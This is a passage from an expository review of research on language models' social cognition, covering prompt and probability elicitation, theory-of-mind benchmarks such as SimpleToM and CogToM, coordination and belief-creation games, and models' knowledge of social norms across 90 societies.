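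Much of the gain also came from the conversion to the experts' scale. Without it, the models' average rose only from 0.394 to 0.415, and just two of the eleven were clearly above expert agreement. The models ranked the faces well but did not use the scale as the experts did, and correcting this for a new set of images would require expert ratings for some of those images. For four models, the researchers also had to begin the answer with "Answer:". Without this, three of the four gave almost no probability to either "yes" or "no".

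The method helped much less with real photographs. Hallmen and colleagues had models name the expression in 2,052 pictures of people, each posing one of six expressions. Reading probabilities raised accuracy by three percentage points on average, but two models got worse. When the researchers removed the neutral expression, average accuracy fell by about two points. This task has one right answer per picture and no scale of intensity, so it couldn't show the kind of gain seen with the portraits. The evidence for a large improvement therefore comes only from generated faces in a single benchmark.

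### What better questions cannot explain

Poor elicitation becomes a less plausible explanation when an error persists across many changes to the test. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million examples. The networks chose between the same two answers as people, and sharper vision wouldn't have helped. Those networks are much older than today's vision-language models, but the reasoning still applies. If a current model makes the same mistake with several wordings, with practice examples, and in the probabilities it assigns as well as the text it writes, it probably lacks something the task requires.

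A model that fails a test might still pass with a prompt no one has tried. No experiment can rule this out, but it becomes less likely with each reasonable prompt that fails. Searching for prompts can also make a model look better than it is, if researchers try dozens and report the best score on the same questions they used to choose the prompt. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

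An ability that a special method reveals may still be missing in ordinary use. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed, under appropriate conditions, when it "tries". It is hard to decide which conditions are appropriate. A developer with access to probabilities can use Gemma's slight response to an elated face, but a person who asks Gemma in a chat whether the face shows elation will almost certainly be told "no". When Hallmen and colleagues reduced the eleven models' probabilities to yes or no answers, agreement with the experts fell to 0.362, lower than with the written lists.

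The same problem arises when a prompt helps a model apply what it has inferred about someone's beliefs. Users who don't know the prompt will get the mistakes it was meant to prevent. A developer can add the prompt to every conversation automatically, but then the relevant score is the finished product's score on the questions its users ask.

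## Do models have a working theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to use those inferences to predict their actions. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief story, a method that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In their story, Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The children then say where Maxi will look for it. Very young children usually choose the cupboard that now holds the chocolate. Between about four and six, most start to choose the one where Maxi left it, which means they can distinguish his belief from what they know.

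In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that language models had begun to pass theory-of-mind tests. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-3.5 scored 93% in his early results, comparable to nine-year-olds. A research assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis wrote forty new stories so that models couldn't rely on recalling published ones. GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4 is the stronger model, so its lower age equivalent probably reflects a stricter test.

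Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, replied by making small changes to the stories. In one common type of story, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still said she believed it was chocolate. This suggests that the model didn't understand why Sam was wrong in the original story.

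Later models did better on broader tests. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues published results from five kinds of task. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal language. But passing a test based on a famous story is weak evidence of theory of mind, because the model may have seen the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the story of Maxi and its answer appear all over the internet.

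Researchers now disagree less about whether models give the right answers than about how they arrive at them. People seem to predict what Maxi will do from a simple causal model: he wants the chocolate and believes it is in the first cupboard, so he goes there. The same causal model lets us work out that he won't go to either cupboard if he has lost his appetite. If he goes straight to the second one, we can infer that someone told him the chocolate had been moved. A language model might have something similar, or it might have learned how such stories usually end. Either would produce the right answer about Maxi, so researchers need tests where the two would produce different answers.

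### Testing GPT-4o for a theory

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take the word "theory" literally. They argue that a theory of mind needs three properties:

- It must be coherent, which means that it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions.
- It must be abstract, so that it works equally well in situations that differ only on the surface.
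- It must be consistent, so that the same causal model also works backwards, from actions to the beliefs and desires behind them.

A system could meet all three with a theory of mind quite unlike ours. The researchers therefore tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent with each other, rather than whether they matched people's answers. They built two situations in which a character chooses between an easy option and a harder one.

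| | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Easy option | A box right beside him | A film that starts in 5 minutes |
| Costly option | A basket about 50 steps away | A film that starts in 90 minutes |
| What he believes about each | It holds apples, oranges or both | It is an action film, a romance or both |
| What he likes | Apples, oranges or both | Action films, romances or both |

The films last two hours, so he can't see both. Every case in one world has an exact counterpart in the other.

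In ContainerWorld, the character can't see into the containers, so their real contents shouldn't affect his choice. That leaves nine combinations of beliefs and three of likes, or 27 cases. He should walk to the basket only if he believes the box holds nothing but a fruit he dislikes and the basket holds one he likes, which happens in four cases. "Box" is therefore the right prediction in the other 23, or 85%.

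In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o every combination of beliefs, desires and real contents, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "box" and "basket". Of the several simple rules they compared, its probabilities best fit the one that combined beliefs, desires and effort. They fit a rule that always chose the box less well, so GPT-4o must have correctly sent the character across the room in some of the few cases that called for it. The researchers count this as tentative evidence of coherence.

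MovieWorld gave weaker results. The full rule still matched GPT-4o's predictions best, but less closely, and the next best rule ignored beliefs altogether. GPT-4o's predictions in the two worlds correlated at only 0.48. When it was asked to infer the mental state behind an action, its answers about beliefs correlated at 0.78 across the two worlds, but its answers about desires correlated at only 0.18. GPT-4o did noticeably worse in MovieWorld, but its answers still fitted the full rule better than any of the cruder ones, so the paper's abstract is inaccurate in saying that it failed a logically equivalent task.

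The study also had no human participants. Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1, but walking 50 steps and waiting an extra 85 minutes are quite different demands. People might feel surer that someone will cross a room for an apple than that he will wait over an hour for a romance, and then their predictions wouldn't correlate perfectly either. The correlation of 0.18 for desires is harder to explain this way.

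To test consistency, they worked out what GPT-4o's own predictions imply about mental states, using Bayes' rule:

P(likes | action, beliefs) ∝ P(action | likes, beliefs) × P(likes).

Suppose the character believes that the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and he walks to the basket. GPT-4o gives this action a probability of 0.90 if he likes only apples, 0.05 if he likes only oranges, and 0.10 if he likes both (these numbers are invented). If all three preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he likes only apples, given his action, is 0.90 / 1.05, or about 0.86. A consistent model should give roughly the same figure when asked directly what he likes.

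Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient test. They took the mental state that GPT-4o had inferred from an action, put it back into the story, and checked whether GPT-4o predicted that action. Many different inferences could pass, so a consistent model should nearly always pass. GPT-4o scored below the maximum on both tests in both worlds. They conclude that its predictions of actions are unrelated to its inferences about mental states, but these scores only show that the two don't fully agree.

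They expect other models to do no better, because models struggle to recover causal structure from data. As evidence, they cite the study of the small model trained on Manhattan taxi routes, but later researchers found an accurate street map in that model. GPT-4o may likewise have a sound model of other minds but apply it badly, and these tests of its answers can't rule that out.

### From what Mary knows to what Mary does

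A person who understands that Maxi has a false belief will normally use it to predict what he does. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models do the same with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it from a supermarket shelf to the till. There are three questions about each story:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
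- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The first question tests explicit theory of mind, because it asks directly about a mental state. The other two test applied theory of mind, because the model has to account for what Mary doesn't know without being prompted to. The stories leave out words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might hint that beliefs matter.

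An updated version of the study covers 21 models, including GPT-5. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several others were right about awareness more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy fell by at least 30 points when they predicted behaviour. OpenAI's o1-preview predicted behaviour best, with 84.1% accuracy. GPT-5 is much newer but did worse, so newer models aren't always better at this. Gu and colleagues report that accuracy fell further when models judged whether the behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was right about awareness 93.0% of the time, behaviour 40.6% and reasonableness 22.3%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each question.

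Many models scored far below chance. GPT-3.5 was right about behaviour only 7.6% of the time because it almost always predicted that people like Mary would report the mould. It answered as if she knew everything in the story, much as a three-year-old says Maxi will look where the chocolate actually is. Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions, but they kept only stories that all three annotators had approved, so we would expect people to agree about them.

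Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured the difference between the two kinds of accuracy:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions.

A paper from October tested three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. On SimpleToM, their accuracy was 21.0 to 71.9 points higher on the awareness question than on the two applied questions, which cover behaviour and reasonableness. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap. It was right about awareness 99.4% of the time, behaviour 28.9% and reasonableness 26.2%, an average of 27.5% on the applied questions. Its average over all three questions was 51.5%. A developer who saw only that figure might think the model was guessing, when it was almost always right about awareness and usually wrong on the other two questions.

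The near-perfect score on the awareness question may also overstate what models can infer. Mary and her counterparts are unaware in every SimpleToM story, so the right answer is always "no", and a model with a strong tendency to answer "no" would do very well without inferring anything. A control like Ullman's transparent bag would help. If the crisps were in a clear packet and Mary looked straight at the mould, a model that understood the situation would have to change all three of its answers.

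The question about reasonableness can also be read in two ways, because paying for mouldy crisps is a bad decision given all the facts but a good one given what Mary knew. GPT-oss-20B agreed with the official answer only 3.1% of the time, so it may have been judging the purchase by its result. That would still be a serious fault in a system that helps to assess complaints or accidents, because it would blame people for things they couldn't have known.

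On other tests, the gap was small or reversed. On OpenToM, which uses longer stories with several characters, it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows characters through five scenes as their mental states change, Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. These results don't show that the models apply their knowledge well. Accuracy on DynToM was low throughout. GPT-oss-20B got 13.0% right, about what guessing would get, and a model that guesses on every question would show no gap. The explicit and applied questions are also less closely linked than in SimpleToM. On OpenToM, for example, the explicit questions are about characters' attitudes and the applied ones are about their beliefs, so the applied questions don't directly test whether a model can use an attitude it has just identified.

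### What help can recover

A wrong prediction about Mary could mean that the model lacks the reasoning that leads from ignorance to action, or that it can do this reasoning but usually doesn't. Saxena and colleagues compared several kinds of help. A reminder put the model's own answer about Mary's awareness into the prompt before the question about her behaviour. An answered example showed it another story of the same type with the correct prediction. They also tried test-time training, in which they briefly trained a small add-on to the network on the answered example, asked the question, and then reset the add-on. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on behaviour changed as follows:

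| Help | Behaviour predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Test-time training | 37.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% |
| Answered example | 66.0% |
| Reminder and test-time training | 69.7% |

The reminder is the most informative of these because it adds only the model's own answer. Llama had already answered correctly that, for example, Mary didn't know about the mould, and it got more than twice as many predictions right when it was reminded of such answers. At least some of its failures therefore came from not using information it could infer. Gu and colleagues had found the same with GPT-4o, whose accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8% with a reminder.

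The answered example is weaker evidence. The right prediction in SimpleToM is always what an unaware person would do, so a single example could teach a model to pick that kind of answer without inferring what Mary knows. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate this effect from better reasoning. The example also lowered Llama's accuracy on the third question, about reasonableness, from 26.2% to 14.0%, which is hard to explain if the example had taught it to account for people's ignorance in general.

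No kind of help closed the gap. GPT-oss-20B's accuracy on reasonableness rose from 3.1% to 42.2% at best, still worse than a coin toss. On DynToM, the best of the three models reached only 42.2% even when given a table of the characters' correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in every scene. Since the table supplied the correct reading of each scene, most of the remaining errors seem to be mistakes in working out how mental states change from one scene to another.

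Recovery shows that the ordinary test underestimated what a model can do with help, but not that the model had the whole ability all along, since examples and training can also teach it something new. A failure to recover doesn't prove that the ability is missing, either. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that larger models may behave differently.

### Easy for a child, hard for a model

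False beliefs are only one part of theory of mind. For *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) collected 46 types of task, mostly from developmental psychology, and wrote 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models, from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max (2025). The Llama 2 models got about half the answers right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max exceeded 80%. On the types of task that earlier benchmarks already covered, average accuracy on most items was between 90 and 100%, so those older tests can no longer distinguish the best models.

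The failures were concentrated in tasks about what other people can perceive. The typical model got only about 20% of these right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Even GPT-5.1 scored 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests whether a model understands that what people know depends on what they have seen. Children usually master this early, yet GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, which children master later. Qwen-7B-Chat, an older model, came close to reversing the order of child development. On six tasks arranged from the earliest learned to the latest, it scored 5, 28, 52, 40, 68 and 71%.

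Tong and colleagues suggest that models pick up social understanding from patterns in text, without the basis in perception that children start from. This fits the idea that models' concepts lack sensory content, and people write more often about hidden feelings than about who was standing where. But the test format may also have contributed to the results, because the models had to answer without reasoning first, and it is hard to work out what someone across a room can see without writing down some of the steps. For one task about viewpoints, the researchers also produced new items by changing the nouns in just five examples, so a model that misread a few layouts would fail many items.

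CogToM's human comparison measures how often pairs of graduate students agreed when labelling the items, so it isn't a test score either. The pairs always agreed on the perception tasks, which shows that those questions have clear answers, but not how well ordinary people would do on them. GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the items, and Tong and colleagues revised or discarded those on which its answer differed from the students'. Both steps could have raised GPT-5.1's score, which makes its 62% on seeing and knowing more striking.

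### Working with another mind

In most of these tests, the model only answers questions about a story. Three studies from the summer of 2026 instead required models to act on what others know or expect. In those studies, the strongest models did much better than the older ones.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model play a game in which both had to pick the same word from a list without communicating. One copy might be a tailor and the other a surgeon, with the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

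- If each knows the other's profession, "stitches" suits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor can work this out.
- If neither knows the other's profession, the researchers expect both to choose "bicycle", the only word with no link to either job.

Fourteen models played ten such scenarios in each condition, with three versions of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. The other models mostly did so in only 20 to 30% of games in the second condition. Random choices would bring both players to the expected word about 6% of the time, so this is better than chance but poor for a puzzle with a clear solution. The failures usually happened because the tailor didn't allow for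 what the surgeon didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

Rocca and colleagues found that many failures occurred because models lost track of who knew what. In other games, models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose different words, which resembles the gap in SimpleToM. They call the work a pilot study, and people haven't played the game yet. It isn't obvious that two people would settle on "bicycle". A tailor who saw "scalpel" on the list might well guess that the partner was a surgeon and choose "stitches". Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning, so the scenarios may reflect its associations between words and jobs.

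The second study did include people. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the false-belief test. Models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving them and objects between rooms. To make Liam falsely believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, a model could bring both of them there, send Liam out, and then move Ava somewhere else. Harder tasks involved what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combined up to three goals. Each task had a matching version in which the model only read a finished story and answered questions about it.

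Slater and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks. Forty people recruited online did 15 tasks each with a click-and-drag version. The published counts give these success rates for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Model | Answered every question about the story | Created the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
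| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5 in the first column, but GPT-5 was more than twice as good at creating the beliefs. A test with only questions would not have shown this difference. Only GPT-5 did better than the human participants, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as them. The participants had passed two simple screening tasks, but they had only one attempt at each item and no special reason to try hard, so experts might do better.

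People and models both had more trouble creating false beliefs than true ones, probably because a false belief requires hiding something from a character. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other strong models. Slater and colleagues also report that models' success varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a hotel, and they suggest that models may rely more on associations between words. The evidence for this is thin in GPT-5's false-belief tasks, where the success rate had a standard deviation of about 4 points across the five settings. With only 88 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce that much variation.

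The third study, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), tested four families of models against an opponent in two games between August and October 2025. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The player was always the employee, and the employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek earned significantly less, but all three improved when prompted to predict the employer's choice first. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 also earned about as much as people.

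GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini all earned more with the prompt, but only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped some models by making their play less repetitive rather than by helping them predict their opponent.

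The other game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that looked zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the program it faced and did better than people. But people had three seconds per choice and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models had the game's history in their prompt. A fairer comparison would give people the same written record and more time.

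GPT-5 can act on others' beliefs at least as well as people in some games, although GPT-3.5 failed the transparent-bag task. It is still unclear whether GPT-5 does so with the causal model that Muchovej and colleagues looked for. The characters in Slater's tasks have no goals and go wherever the model sends them, so a model could succeed just by tracking who saw what. On SimpleToM, GPT-5 also did much worse at predicting what an unaware person would do than at saying that the person was unaware. Testing action prediction in full takes only 243 questions for each of the two worlds, fruit and films. Putting those questions to a current model and to people would show whether the newer successes depend on a more consistent theory of mind or only on playing the games better.

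## Do models know social norms beyond an average?

Predicting how people will act, or how others will react, requires knowing what they consider appropriate as well as what they believe. A social norm is a shared expectation about which behaviour is appropriate in a situation. Most norms are unwritten, and they depend heavily on the setting. Singing, for example, is fine in your own room but odd in a lift. Someone who understands norms well knows how people in their own country judge an act on average, but also that people elsewhere may judge it differently, that people at home disagree about it, and who is likely to object.

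### Closer to the average than individual people

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 555 people in the United States. The human ratings came from a January 2023 survey of 555 scenarios, which paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and kissing, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

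The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating Americans would give, and used the mean of five answers per scenario. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and the other three models in August. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average human ratings. The researchers then measured how far each participant's ratings were from the averages, and counted how many participants were further off than each model.

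| Model | Average error (points) | People beaten | People beaten when the model's answers are rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

People could only answer in whole numbers, so the last column is fairer. The paper's abstract gives the unrounded figure for GPT-4.5 but rounded figures for the others, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look slightly bigger than it was. GPT-5's estimates explained a little more of the variation than GPT-4.5's (91%), even though they were further from the averages. This means GPT-5 ordered the scenarios better but placed them less accurately on the scale.

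Models may be good at estimating average opinion because they learn from text that records what people think. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* treats a model as an aggregator of those opinions. On this assumption, the more often people endorse a statement in the training text, the more likely the model is to accept it, so it should do best when asked for an average.

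### Could a person have won?

The models' task was to predict the average rating, while people gave their own. A participant who knew exactly what most Americans think of kissing at the movies, but personally didn't mind it, would score lower for answering truthfully.

We can estimate how much this matters. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. The paper gives a median standard error of 0.32, with about 40 ratings per scenario, so a typical standard deviation is 0.32 × √40, or about 2 points. If personal ratings scatter normally around the average with standard deviation σ, the expected distance between one rating and the average is

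σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ,

which is 1.6 points when σ is 2. A typical person would therefore be off by 1.6 points even if they knew every norm perfectly, more than twice GPT-4.5's error of 0.68. Luck wouldn't help much either. Over 50 ratings, nearly everyone's average error would fall between 1.2 and 2.0. Real ratings aren't normally distributed, and people disagree much more about some scenarios than others, so these figures are rough. But they show that GPT-4.5 could have beaten all 555 participants without knowing any norm better than they did.

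Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ. They argue that people rating appropriateness mostly report a shared standard and only partly their own preference, so each participant was also estimating what society thinks. They cite research showing that people regularly try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgments. If they are right, the scatter in people's ratings is largely error, and a model with smaller errors knows the norm better.

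This is plausible for some of the scatter. A dog lover can still report that a dog doesn't belong in church. But the defence holds only if most of the scatter is this kind of error, and the survey can't show that. The researchers suggest asking people to predict the average too. If people's predictions were much closer to the average than their own ratings are, most of the models' advantage would disappear.

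Häggström (2025), in the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms*, considers the contest biased in people's favour because their answers define what counts as correct. But people have that advantage only as a group. Each participant contributed only about a fortieth of any average and was compared with a model that was predicting that average.

The 89% is a strong result and doesn't depend on the contest, but it would be more informative next to a simple baseline. Much of the variation probably comes from general differences between behaviours and between situations. For example, fighting is worse than laughing almost everywhere, and churches are stricter than parks. A rule that only combined each behaviour's average with each situation's average might also explain a good deal of the variation, but the researchers didn't report how well such a rule would do.

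### Errors that several models share

That simple rule would fail where a behaviour and a situation combine unusually, and several of the models' largest errors are of this type. Here are five of the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 judged least accurately. A negative number means the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
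|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the models thought of someone reading privately during the service. Similarly, "mumble" is usually a negative word, but mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Strimling and colleagues think the models overrate kissing in a cinema because films and novels show it so often and seldom show it annoying people nearby.

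All four models made the same kind of error about mumbling and kissing. They didn't all make the same mistake about reading in church, which GPT-5 rated too high, and only GPT-4.5 was far off about waving. Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. A small part of this correlation must come from scoring every model against the same imprecise averages, but the rest suggests that the models learned similar mistakes from similar text. A second model would therefore be a poor check on the first one's advice about etiquette.

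The researchers conclude that complete social understanding may require lived experience, but the errors don't establish this. For example, "reading in church" is ambiguous as written, and specifying a hymn book in the prompt might have corrected the error.

### The same behaviour in 90 societies

The same research group later tested whether models know how norms differ between societies (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*). They used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies from 2023 and 2024. Participants rated 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers first asked GPT-5 to estimate each society's average rating for every scenario. In April 2026 they registered two predictions, which they then tested on GPT-5.4,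 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers used one measure for the size of the differences between societies and another for their pattern. Suppose people in three societies rate kissing in a park at −1, 0 and +1 on average, and a model estimates −0.4, 0 and +0.4. The model has put the societies in the right order but made them too similar. The first measure is the standard deviation of the model's estimates divided by that of the real averages, which is 0.4 here. The second is the correlation between the estimates and the real averages, which is 1 here. A model that estimated +1, 0 and −1 would have a ratio of 1 but a correlation of −1, because its differences are the right size but in the wrong direction. The researchers calculated both measures for each scenario and averaged each measure over all 150.

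| Model | Size of differences between societies (1 = correct) | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society | People beaten, average society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

Within a given society, the models were good at telling more acceptable scenarios from less acceptable ones. But when they compared societies on a single scenario, they underestimated the differences by more than half and were only weakly able to identify which societies were stricter. Both results are possible because societies agree on a lot. A model that had learned only the world's average view of each scenario would get most of the ordering right in most countries without capturing how any country differs from the others.

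The last column compares models with individuals, as the US study did. GPT-5, which was in both studies, beat nearly everyone in the US study, but here it beat only 55% of people in the average society and 5% in its worst. The two studies used different scenarios and scales, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on this comparison but had the lowest correlation across societies, so coming close to people's averages seems to be weak evidence that a model knows how cultures differ.

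Noise in the survey explains little of this. The noise ceiling was a correlation of about 0.90, and correcting for it and for variation in the models' answers raised their correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The samples are a bigger worry, because they weren't nationally representative and about 70% of participants were students. But on three questions about values, the survey's averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. If its averages for norms are about as good, a model with an accurate picture of each country should have scored far above 0.33. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students also made almost no difference.

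### Kissing, talking and headphones

The models did much better on some behaviours than others. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of the behaviours was much the same for the other models.

Eriksson and colleagues linked this to vulgarity. The survey had also asked what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem. The more often people chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", the better the models knew which societies disapproved. This pattern, one of two predictions the researchers had registered, held after they accounted for how much societies differed on each scenario. They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over sex and decency than about whether one may chat in a library.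 The explanation is provisional because there were only 15 behaviours, and two of them were far ahead of the rest.

It does fit an additional test in which the models estimated how norms had changed since an earlier survey, conducted between 2000 and 2003 in 26 of the societies. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.46, GPT-5's at about 0.24 and Claude Opus 4.6's at about 0.23, while GPT-5.4's didn't correlate with them at all. But ten of the 120 scenarios involved listening to music on headphones, which people came to accept as the devices spread. Without those ten, Gemini's correlation fell to 0.35 and the others' to zero or slightly below. The original correlations for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 thus seem to reflect only this one well-known change.

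The evidence here is mixed on the common claim that models know Western societies best. The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, but most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings were spread. The models also reproduced how societies differ from the world average at least as well in Asia as in the West. When the prompt named no country, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth to its estimates for Australia. Those answers weren't especially close to what Americans said in the survey.

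### Would asking in Turkish help?

Testing in English might understate what a model has learned about Turkish norms, for example, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models' answers differed more between societies. These differences grew most for Claude Opus 4.6, from 41% of their real size to 82%, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

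A second test shows how this can happen. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When they asked Claude every question in German, even those about Brazil and China, its estimates differed more between countries than they had in English. When they asked about each country in its own language, the differences grew further, to 80% of their real size. But the extra variation didn't follow the real differences. For each point of difference between the surveyed societies, Claude's estimates moved in the right direction by 0.40 points in English and 0.41 in the local languages. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, became a little more accurate, though neither improvement was larger than its standard error.

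The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia is especially well controlled because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the measured differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

The researchers leave the cause of the failures open. The models may have little information about particular societies, the prompts may not draw it out, or the models may be bad at turning what they know into numbers. A tendency to avoid extreme numbers can't explain the failures, because within each society the models' ratings varied more than people's did. Changing the question or the response scale didn't help much.

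The weak correlations point towards missing or unused information, since poor use of the scale can't easily produce them. If a model knew the real pattern and halved every difference, its correlation would still be perfect. Weak information could also explain why the differences were too small. A sensible forecaster who knows little about Mongolia will guess something near the world average. For a forecaster who minimises squared error,

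standard deviation of forecasts / standard deviation of real values = correlation between them.

With a correlation of 0.27, the most accurate forecasts would therefore show differences only 27% as large as the real ones, but GPT-5's were 49% as large. The models' estimates understate the differences between societies, yet they seem to contain so little information about each society that shrinking the differences further would make them more accurate. Telling a model to exaggerate cultural differences would probably add stereotypes rather than accurate information.

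This doesn't show whether the models lack the information or it is just hard to elicit. One test would be to give a model a few of a society's real averages and see whether it then predicts the others better. Another would be to look for the differences in the model's internal representations, but that requires open models, and all four models here are closed.

### When people at home disagree

An average also hides disagreement within a society. Americans' average rating for kissing at the movies was 4.57 out of 9, which could mean that nearly everyone is indifferent, or that half approve and half are disgusted.

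Researchers often try to recover this spread by asking a model the same question many times and treating its answers as if from different people. But these answers usually vary much less than people's do. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models about the spread directly. In response to some prompts, a model estimated the average and standard deviation of people's ratings, and the researchers built a distribution from those two numbers. In response to others, it stated what share of people would choose each answer.

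The tests of these methods used 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated and 38 questions about family values from a survey of 32 countries. The models included GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini for the scenarios, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B for the survey. Asking directly captured the spread of human answers better than the usual strategies did. Part of the apparent uniformity of models' opinions therefore comes from how researchers ask.

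The models also predicted fairly well which questions would divide or confuse people. Other researchers had earlier reported that models misjudged reworded moral scenarios, such as one about someone who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". Dillion and colleagues found that models agreed with people more when people found the scenario clear. But the models were poor at estimating their own errors, so a user couldn't rely on a model to flag its wrong answers.

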